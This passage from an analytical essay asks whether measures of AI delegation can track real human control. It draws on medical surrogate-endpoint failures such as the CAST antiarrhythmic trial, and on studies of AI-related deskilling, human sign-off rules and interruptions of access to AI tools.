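| Unsupervised sessions and interruptions | Anthropic | Delegation, and one kind of human intervention |
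| Commits, releases and app use | Demirer and colleagues, partly with Microsoft's data | Adoption and output |
| Pull requests and reviews at one company | He and colleagues, with the company's data | Adoption, and delegation of review |
| Employment of young workers in exposed jobs | Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | Demand for labour |

None of these records shows one sector leading another by a measurable lag. The closest is a snapshot from Anthropic, in which software accounted for nearly half of the actions Claude took for businesses and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting actions exaggerates software's lead, because programming takes so many of them. To measure a lag, researchers would need the same figure for two sectors over time. For example, if AI systems approved 20% of software changes on their own in 2026 and 20% of insurance claims on their own in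 2029, the lag would be three years. Anthropic leaves open whether other sectors will follow at all. People can run code to see whether it works, but checking an AI system's legal or medical work may take considerable effort.

Establishing an association between an indicator and an outcome requires both to vary across a number of cases. One sector is one case, however many months of data there are, so a rising series in one sector does not establish an association with any outcome. The series will correlate with nearly anything else that rises over the same months. For example, the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic rose between February and August 2026, as did the temperature in most of the northern hemisphere.

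He and colleagues avoided this problem for productivity because the developers they studied started using AI at different times, which let them separate the effect of the tools from the general trend. The same approach could work for human control, with companies in place of developers. Researchers would need many companies that began delegating reviews at different times, and a measure for each, such as how long its staff would take to resume reviewing without AI.

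## Randomised trials in which the marker improved and patients did worse

Even a strong association across many companies would only support a forecast. Heart doctors once had a similarly strong association, a plausible mechanism and drugs that moved the marker, so they prescribed the drugs. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then showed that two of the drugs were killing patients.

### Why extra beats looked like a good target

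A heart attack damages muscle in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and damaged ventricles often produce extra beats before they have filled with blood. People who had these extra beats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors could explain the link, since an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic electrical state in which the heart stops pumping and the patient soon dies without an electric shock. The philosopher Jeremy Howick cites large studies that linked between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to abnormal rhythms (quoted in Leefmann, 2021, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*).

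Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that the drug companies' own data, from more than 3,000 patients, showed no sign of serious danger. Researchers studied in the 1970s and 1980s whether suppression saved lives, but their studies were too small to settle the question, according to Wiki Journal Club. Doctors prescribed the drugs anyway, and *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) estimates that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took drugs of this class for a use that regulators had not approved. On the ISPOR task force's scale, extra beats had evidence at levels 2 and 3 but none at level 1.

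### What the trial did

CAST began enrolling patients at 27 clinical centres in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 according to Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

Before randomisation, every patient went through a run-in, during which they tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, and doctors checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started the run-in, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. Of these, 1,455 received encainide, flecainide or one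 of their placebos, and 272 received moricizine or its placebo.

CAST was an unusually direct test of the marker because its run-in excluded patients whose extra beats continued despite treatment. If the trial had included them, supporters of the marker could have blamed a bad result on poor suppression. The run-in also favoured the drugs, since patients who died during it were never randomised.

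In April 1989 the organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial. Of the 730 patients on these drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, a risk 2.5 times as high. Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms and non-fatal cardiac arrests totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo, a risk 3.6 times as high.

The final analysis, published in 1991, covered 1,498 patients with a mean follow-up of 10 months. NEJM Journal Watch gives the totals in the bottom row:

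| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

From these counts, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 2.4 and the risk of death from an abnormal rhythm by 2.6. They caused roughly one extra death for every 21 people who took them. The better-known ratios of 2.5 and 3.6 come from the preliminary report, though later accounts sometimes quote them for the 1,498 patients.

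A doctor would have struggled to notice this harm without a placebo group. About one in twelve treated patients died within ten months, and their heart disease would have seemed enough to explain it. Pratt and Moye add that the deaths were spread over the whole follow-up, so there was no cluster after the first doses to suggest that the drugs were responsible. They also found that the placebo group's rate of death from abnormal rhythms was unusually low, about the same as in earlier trials of heart attack survivors who had no such rhythms. The run-in may have contributed to this low rate by excluding patients whose abnormal beats the drugs failed to suppress, if those patients were sicker. In that case, simply comparing patients with and without suppression would have made the drugs look protective.

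Lane and Tinker (2017) report in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* that the trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, with similar results. They also describe a trial of d-sotalol, which blocks potassium channels instead of sodium channels. That trial also stopped early, after 5.0% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 3.1% on placebo.

### How suppressing extra beats can cause fatal rhythms

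Each heartbeat is an electrical wave that passes from cell to cell. A cell fires when sodium rushes in through channels in its membrane. Encainide and flecainide block some of these channels, which makes it harder for a stray beat to start but also slows every wave.

Normally a wave dies out because the cells behind it need time to recover before they can fire again. The danger is re-entry, in which a wave travels around a loop of tissue, returns to cells that have already recovered, and keeps circling. Lane and Tinker explain when this can happen using a simple product:

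wavelength = conduction speed × recovery time

The wavelength is the length of tissue that cannot yet fire again, and the wave can keep circling only if it is shorter than the loop. If the wave travels at 50 centimetres per second and the tissue takes 0.25 seconds to recover, the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so in a 10-centimetre loop the wave reaches tissue that has not recovered and stops. If a drug cuts the speed to 30 centimetres per second, the wavelength falls to 7.5 centimetres and the wave can circle indefinitely. Flecainide also lengthens the recovery time, which helps the patient by lengthening the wavelength, so the result depends on which change is larger.

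Re-entry also needs a wave that goes round the loop in one direction only. An extra beat usually spreads both ways, and the two waves meet and cancel. *Ischemia-Related Subcellular Redistribution of Sodium Channels Enhances the Proarrhythmic Effect* (Tsumoto, Ashihara and colleagues, 2014) used a computer model to show how a drug could prevent the waves from cancelling. With half the sodium channels blocked, healthy tissue still carried an extra beat unless it came within 178 milliseconds of the one before. In tissue at the edge of the damaged area, the limit rose from 181 milliseconds without the drug to 298 with it. A beat that came between 178 and 298 milliseconds after the previous one could pass through the healthy tissue but stop at the damaged tissue. In the simulated loop, these one-way blocks led to re-entry.

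The risk of a fatal rhythm is roughly the number of extra beats multiplied by the chance that any one of them starts it. In a hypothetical case, a drug that removed 80% of the extra beats but made each remaining one ten times as likely to start a fatal rhythm would double the risk (0.2 × 10 = 2). The marker would still improve, because a heart monitor counts only the beats.

This explanation comes largely from models, and Tsumoto and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about why the patients did badly. The drugs also weaken the heart's contractions. Most of the table's 17 deaths from other heart causes involved shock after another heart attack or heart failure, so weaker pumping may have contributed.

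### Cholesterol, blood sugar and red blood cells

Cholesterol had a better record as a surrogate than extra beats, which nobody had adequately tested before CAST. The statistician Thomas Fleming reviewed that record in a talk recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Fifty trials of early treatments, including diets and hormones, had lowered LDL cholesterol by about 10% without improving overall survival, because more deaths from other causes offset the drop in deaths from coronary heart disease. Statins then lowered LDL by about 30%, and the size of the reduction began to predict better survival.

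Torcetrapib seemed especially promising because it raised HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, as well as lowering LDL. Researchers tested it in combination with atorvastatin, a statin. Both markers improved, but researchers had to stop the trial early because patients who received torcetrapib had more deaths, heart attacks and strokes. Fleming said that, until torcetrapib, results from different kinds of treatment had appeared to support cholesterol as a surrogate.

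ACCORD, a trial in people with type 2 diabetes, differed from both cases because it tested a target for the marker itself. The marker was haemoglobin A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months and which doctors use to judge long-term control. The trial's intensive strategy aimed to lower A1c to normal, and mortality rose. That result alone does not show whether the harm came from the low A1c or from the treatments used to reach it. If a government set a target for a delegation signal and outcomes got worse, it would have the same difficulty identifying the cause, since firms could meet the target in many ways.

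Fleming also described a trial in patients with kidney failure, who often have a low haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells). The trial compared the standard dose of Epogen, a drug that raises haematocrit, with a higher dose meant to restore it to normal. Within each group, a haematocrit 10 points higher was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly 10 points on average, so the researchers could have expected at least 25% fewer deaths. Instead, the death rate was 30% higher than on the standard dose.

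The trial is a real case of the surrogate paradox. The two findings are compatible because patients who reached a high haematocrit may have been healthier to begin with, while the larger dose harmed patients in another way, partly, Fleming thought, by promoting blood clots.

### Four ways a surrogate fails

Fleming and David DeMets sorted such failures into four kinds in 1996, including the three that Weir and Taylor describe.

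The marker may not be on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV are less likely to pass on the virus if they have a high count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But Fleming said that raising the count with the drug interleukin-2 late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the count is not part of how the virus reaches the child.

Sometimes the marker lies on a causal path, but the disease also causes harm by other paths that the treatment doesn't affect. Some antibiotic-resistant bacteria live in the gut and can cause dangerous blood infections. Researchers considered judging a drug by whether it cleared these bacteria from the gut, which would have avoided a trial of more than 1,000 patients. But the same bacteria can live on the skin, so a patient with a clear gut test could still develop a blood infection.

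A treatment may also help patients without changing the marker. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers planned to judge gamma-interferon by how well it restored this killing, partly to spare half the children three placebo injections a week, but they decided to count infections instead. The drug cut serious infections by 70% and had no measurable effect on bacterial killing, so researchers would have rejected it if they had measured only the marker.

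Finally, the treatment may affect the outcome through mechanisms unrelated to the disease process. Fleming put encainide and flecainide in this category, and torcetrapib probably belongs there too. ACCORD is harder to classify because its treatment strategy could have caused harm in several ways at once.

Each kind of failure has a possible counterpart for delegation. The examples in this table are analogies, not findings:

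| How the marker fails | Analogy for delegation |
|---|---|
| It lies off the causal path | Firms with strong human control tend to have long written policies on AI, but a law requiring longer policies would not change who makes the decisions. |
| It captures one of several paths | A rule restores human approval of software changes while AI systems continue to set the same firms' budgets and choose their staff. |
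| It misses the treatment's path | A law gives managers a reliable way to switch off their AI systems, which increases human control without changing the share of software changes that people approve. |
| The treatment acts outside the process | Firms meet an approval rule by moving their best engineers out of emergency response, so more changes get a review but nobody is left who can stop a failing system. |

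The third row matters as much as the others, because a government could abandon a policy that worked if the indicator stayed flat.

The four kinds are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Fleming pointed out that even a perfect match between the predicted and actual effects would not show that a marker captured everything a drug does to patients. A diabetes drug might cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by exactly the 20% that its effect on A1c predicted, but only because a benefit and a harm, both unrelated to A1c, cancelled out. Researchers observe only the net effect, and the next drug might have the harm without the benefit.

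### How far the harm depended on the patients

After CAST, guidelines advised against flecainide in many kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accept the trial's findings but argue that doctors have applied them too widely. Only about a fifth of the trial's patients had a left ventricle that pumped normally, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen or bypass their blocked arteries. Many therefore probably still had heart muscle that was short of blood, where slowed conduction is especially dangerous.

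A subgroup analysis of CAST supports this view. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues separated patients by whether their heart attack had left a Q wave, a change on the electrocardiogram. The drugs harmed patients without a Q wave, and Karakasis and colleagues take this as a sign that the shortage of blood mattered more than the scar.

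| | Died or had a cardiac arrest on encainide or flecainide | Died or had a cardiac arrest on placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Q wave | 8.7% | 1.0% | 8.7 |
| Q wave | 7.8% | 4.6% | 1.7 |

The ratio of 8.7 is less certain than it looks. About a quarter of the patients who entered the run-in had no Q wave, and if the placebo group had a similar share, the 1.0% represents only about two people. But the difference between the groups was statistically significant. During the run-in, the drugs had suppressed extra beats about equally often in patients with and without a Q wave, so the marker did not indicate which patients the drugs would harm most.

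It is less clear whether a recent heart attack was decisive, because the reported timings are hard to reconcile. Karakasis and colleagues report that about 78% of patients entered within 30 days of their attack, but Akiyama and colleagues put the average start of follow-up at 129 days, with a standard deviation of 158.

The newer evidence on flecainide is mixed. In one study of patients with an irregular heartbeat and stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of matched patients on another class of drugs. In another, patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on sotalol. In both studies, doctors chose which drug each patient received, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Karakasis and colleagues call this evidence "hypothesis-generating" and do not recommend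 that doctors change their practice yet. Lavalle, Trivigno and colleagues (2021), in *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, argue for wider use, though one of them works for a drug company, Dompé Farmaceutici.

If Karakasis and colleagues are right, CAST does not show that flecainide is dangerous for everyone with heart disease. Extra beats would still not be a valid surrogate, because doctors would need to know about a patient's arteries and how strongly the heart pumps, and counting extra beats would not provide that information.

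### Mechanistic reasoning or commercial influence

Philosophers disagree about what went wrong before the trial. Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should not rely on mechanisms when the body is complex and they understand it poorly. It was plausible that extra beats led to fibrillation, but treating patients on that basis killed some of them. In his view, statistical evidence from randomised trials is often a better guide, and researchers can establish that a treatment works without knowing the mechanism.

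Bennett Holman replies that this leaves out how the profession came to accept the mechanism. In Holman's history, as Leefmann summarises it, experts disagreed at first. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment to suppress the beats. The FDA and drug companies then organised a conference to decide what evidence new drugs would need. Its chairman, the cardiologist Joel Morganroth, had company support, and according to Holman he prevented critics from properly debating the hypothesis. The conference endorsed suppression of extra beats as an endpoint. The FDA accepted this, although several of its members recognised that suppression did not guarantee a benefit to patients.

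The companies then promoted the drugs heavily by publishing the same studies several times, paying for seminars and recruiting cardiologists into trials meant partly to get them used to prescribing the drugs. Holman concludes that the case is one of massive commercial bias and gives no sufficient reason to rank statistical evidence above mechanistic evidence. Leefmann calls the result "manufactured certainty", but he accepts Holman's history for the sake of argument and does not check it independently.

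Holman's account explains why so many doctors trusted the marker, but it does not make the original inference any safer. An independent panel might still have believed that suppression would save lives, and Pratt and Moye describe the results as especially surprising because researchers had thought these patients were at low risk from the drugs. Howick's conclusion, however, seems too broad. Doctors had long known that drugs for abnormal rhythms could also cause them, so the mechanism they relied on was incomplete. Fleming's position lies between the two. He wanted a much better understanding of the disease and the treatment, and he also wanted evidence from many trials because complete understanding is almost impossible.

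Commercial influence is a concern for delegation too, because AI companies produce many of the available figures and have a financial interest in which ones regulators accept. A company could report every figure accurately and still benefit if regulators judged it by the share of changes that people approve instead of by whether those people catch mistakes.

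## Experiments and interruptions that test human oversight and skill

People can approve more and more AI decisions while losing the ability to catch a mistake. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to change how much people use AI and then measure what those people can do without it. A few studies have assigned AI at random, as CAST assigned its drugs, or compared doctors before and after their clinics introduced it. Governments have also cut off AI tools at short notice, and researchers can study the effects of these unplanned interruptions.

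### Learning with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 people who regularly wrote Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half of them got a chat assistant that could write a complete, correct solution to both coding tasks. The others had only the written instructions and examples. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on how Trio works, what pieces of code do and where the errors are.

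The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The sample was small, and the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. A manager who judged the groups by finished tasks would therefore have preferred the AI group, even though it understood less.

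The gap was widest for questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code most needs. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
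|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

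The people in the first and fourth rows would look almost the same in a company's records because the assistant wrote the code in both cases, yet one group scored 39% and the other 86%. A sector signal based on the share of AI-written code could not distinguish the two groups. However, the groups had only six people in total, and they chose how to work, so those who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments in this field, which randomise the tool or the feedback people get but not how they think while using it.

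The experiment does not show that AI makes its users either "slower" or "dumber", though the software engineer Sean Goedecke observes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people have treated it as proof of both. It covers about an hour of work with one library, Trio, and the participants had instructions to finish as fast as they could, for a flat fee. A programmer who used Trio at work for six months might catch up. The experiment also measured people's failure to gain a new skill, not the loss of one they already had. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents that work alone would do more harm, because the participants had to think about the task to write their questions, but did not test this.

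Keeping the comparison group from using AI was difficult. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25%, so Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. If 35% of the comparison group had secretly used AI in the main study and learnt as little as the AI group, the measured gap would have shrunk from 4.15 points to about 2.7.

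*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a larger randomised trial, with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, in which an early measure and a later one diverged even more clearly. Students with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken unaided. Practice scores normally correlate with exam scores, so a school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have adopted it and harmed its students' exam results.

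AI can also help people learn. In another trial, with 968 participants, people practised responding with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them. Their skills improved by nearly one standard deviation on most of the dimensions measured. These people did the work themselves and the AI system commented on it, whereas the basic tutor could do students' work for them. A count of AI users would not distinguish between these two kinds of use.

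### Losing a skill

Experienced workers are a different case because they learnt their skills before AI arrived. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark suspicious spots on the video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compares only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

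Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the fall in detection rate. The comparison was not randomised, although the centres were taking part in a randomised trial that assigned days with and without AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall.

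The doctors were also much busier after AI arrived. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, counting those done with AI, even though the researchers left out the first 100 at each centre after AI was introduced. Hurried or tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, who also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

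Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance would produce some of that pattern, since a centre with an unusually good autumn would probably have done worse that winter anyway. But chance alone poorly explains the drop in the average, unless the four centres as a group happened to have a good autumn.

Even if AI caused the fall, the harm to patients is uncertain because the detection rate is itself a surrogate. Doctors who find more adenomas tend to prevent more cancers, but some adenomas are more dangerous than others. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, so they may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths. However, these events were rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest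 difference.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, offer a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as inspecting the bowel wall more completely or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI system is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the system switched off.

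In their reply to the letter, Budzyń and two of his co-authors raise a problem for randomised trials of AI. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrived, and now find them in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial comparing colonoscopies with and without AI would show a 6-point benefit from AI, although detection with AI is no higher than it was before AI arrived. The 6 points would be the drop in detection when doctors who had come to rely on AI work without it. Randomisation cannot correct this, because the same doctors treat both groups.

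A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. This measure is a surrogate for the adenoma detection rate, which is itself a surrogate.

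| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. This study was not randomised either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and what they learnt in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

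The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The studies also measured different situations, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a firm that had delegated a task could recover the skill, but might perform badly whenever its AI system failed without warning.

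This is very little evidence for judging doctors in general, let alone an economy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### Adding a human signature

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend it, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. For example, EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State allows agencies some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

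Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies require. He also argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about adopting a faulty system, and by letting them and their suppliers shift the blame to the junior official who signed the decision.

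The policies had a plausible mechanism, since a person who looks at a decision can notice a mistake, but few cited evidence that people do. Antiarrhythmic drugs were used on similar grounds before CAST. A sign-off rule will almost certainly increase the number of human approvals, much as the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but the outcome that matters is whether people stop more wrong decisions.

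A hypothetical agency shows how the two can diverge. It makes 10,000 decisions a month, of which 200 are wrong. At first, its staff check only the 1,000 cases they consider riskiest. Then a new rule requires a person to sign every decision, but the agency hires no more staff, so they have a tenth as much time for each case.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that a person signs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
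| Wrong decisions among them | 100 | 200 |
| Share of those that staff catch | 80% | 30% |
| Wrong decisions that staff catch | 80 | 60 |

Under the rule, human approvals rise tenfold, but the agency catches a quarter fewer mistakes. It would catch as many as before if staff caught 40% of the errors in the cases they reviewed, and more if they caught a higher share. Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how fast people's attention falls as their caseload grows, which a count of approvals doesn't measure.

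Samia Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. According to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), their study found that 52% of the answers were wrong and that users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. People still tended to like the answers because they were comprehensive. The study tested an early version of ChatGPT, and reviewers today would usually face far fewer errors, which could make their job easier or lead them to stop looking for errors.

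Neither Green's review nor Kabir's study can settle whether compulsory approval works. Green surveyed other people's research, much of it about older tools such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Kabir measured how often people miss errors but did not compare people who must sign off with people who need not. A direct test would randomly assign some teams to a sign-off rule, hide known mistakes among every team's cases, and count both the approvals and the mistakes that people stopped. If approvals rose but the number of mistakes stopped did not, the rule would have raised the marker without improving the outcome.

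The quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest that a reviewer who learnt to program by having an AI system write the code may be worse at finding the system's errors. A sign-off rule could then become less effective each year as such reviewers replaced older staff, while the agency still reported that a person had approved every decision. Green's proposal would at least expose this decline. He wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt a system.

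### Taking AI away

The experiments so far gave people AI and then tested them without it, mostly one person at a time. A ban takes AI away from many people at once, so it comes closer to testing whether a society could reverse its dependence. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban later that month.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study programmers. They compared public records for more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain across two periods of four working days, 27 to 30 March and 3 to 6 April. Austria, France and Spain, which had no ban, served as the comparison group.

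The ban had no clear effect on overall output. About 23% of users recorded some productive activity on a typical day, and the ban raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. Less experienced users (a rough label for anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later) seem to have done slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 2 points more likely to record output, though this was only weakly significant, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The one clear negative result was that Italian users became less likely to close issues (recorded bugs and requests).

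A year earlier, the same researchers had reached a very different conclusion. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which used data on just over 8,000 users, reported that the ban cut Italian developers' output by around 50% for two working days. That figure came from releases (finished versions of software) by users who had listed an employer or other organisation, only about 2.4% of whom made a release on any given day. The study found no significant effect on these users' other activity, or on any activity by users who listed no organisation. The first version would have led readers to conclude that programmers already depended heavily on ChatGPT, whereas the second suggests they hardly did.

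Neither version measured the effect of working without AI, because Claude, Google's Bard and Copilot, a popular coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, all still worked. Italians could also get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, and searches for VPNs jumped in the days after the ban began. If 80% of the affected programmers kept access to ChatGPT or switched to something equivalent, and the other 20% lost 15% of their output, the average loss would be 3%, or about 0.7 percentage points on this measure. The study was too imprecise to rule out a loss of that size.

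A more recent interruption affected far more capable systems. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

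The suspension lasted nearly three weeks and came without warning, so users could not prepare for it. But it affected users in every country at once, so researchers cannot compare affected and unaffected countries as the Italian study did. They could instead compare firms that had relied heavily on Fable 5 with similar firms that had used another company's models. This comparison would measure only the loss of the newest models, because the company said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that access to all its other models would continue.

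Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which meant that the Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. An agency that has to replace a supplier may learn more about its dependence than one that waits three weeks. Both events show that a government can quickly interrupt access to an AI model, but there seem to be no published measurements of how either event affected people's work. The same is true of ordinary outages, when an AI service fails for a few hours.

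### Why a short withdrawal can mislead

A brief interruption may understate dependence because people can put work off. A programmer who loses her AI system for an afternoon can answer emails and write the code tomorrow. Her firm can sell what it has already built and put up with small faults for a while. But the first days of an interruption may overstate dependence, since people need time to find old instructions, reassign staff and practise what they used to do.

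Two invented firms show how far this could distort a test. The figures give each firm's output as a percentage of what it was before both of them lost all their AI systems:

| Time since withdrawal | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Three days | 60% | 95% |
| Two months | 90% | 80% |
| Six months | 100% | 50% |

Firm A has to reorganise, but its staff still know how to do the work. Firm B at first relies on finished projects, and then finds that nobody understands its products well enough to repair them. A three-day test would identify A as the dependent firm. The Italian study covered four working days, so it could not have distinguished firms like these. Any drill that measures how long an organisation takes to restore human operation has the same problem, so it has to last until the organisation runs out of work it can postpone.

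How long people used AI beforehand also matters. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when Italy banned it, which was not long enough for most programmers to forget how to work without it. The Polish doctors had decades of practice before they used AI. Withdrawal tests on such people probably understate how dependent later workers will be, because people who learnt the job with AI have no earlier skill to recover. Researchers could check this by reporting results separately for people who trained before and after AI became common in their field.

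A successful withdrawal of AI would not show whether people would choose to work without it. A restoration drill has the same limit. The Italian programmers kept up their output without official access to ChatGPT, but many people in the country apparently looked for a way around the ban within days. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, at least a quarter of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, on a task that took about an hour.

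## Validation across many trials

Shen and Tamkin's experiment produced one estimate of how an AI assistant changes the number of finished tasks (the marker) and one estimate of how it changes understanding (the outcome). Testing 5,000 programmers instead of 52 would have made both estimates more precise, but would still have produced only one of each. If we plot the effect on the marker against the effect on the outcome, the experiment is a single point. A line through a single point can have any slope, so we can't use this experiment to predict another tool's effect on understanding from its effect on finished tasks.

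Methods that work within one trial, such as Prentice's criteria, compare individual patients, so hidden common causes of the surrogate and the outcome can bias them. The alternative is to collect many trials and treat each one as a single observation. Weir and Taylor list two early versions, a Bayesian model by Daniels and Hughes in 1997 and a model by Buyse and colleagues in 2000. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2025) calls this general approach the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

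Daniels and Hughes related the treatment's effect on the true endpoint (T) to its effect on the surrogate (S) by a straight line:

effect on T = intercept + slope × effect on S + leftover variation

If the intercept isn't zero, the line predicts an effect on T even for a treatment that has no effect on S. If the slope is zero, knowing the effect on S doesn't help predict the effect on T. The leftover variation shows how far trials fall from the line, and so how wrong a prediction for the next trial could be.

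### The two-stage method

Buyse and colleagues first fitted one large model to both outcomes across all the trials. This took so much computation that their simpler two-stage version was usually preferable.

The first stage analyses each trial separately. For patient j in trial i, with Z equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others:

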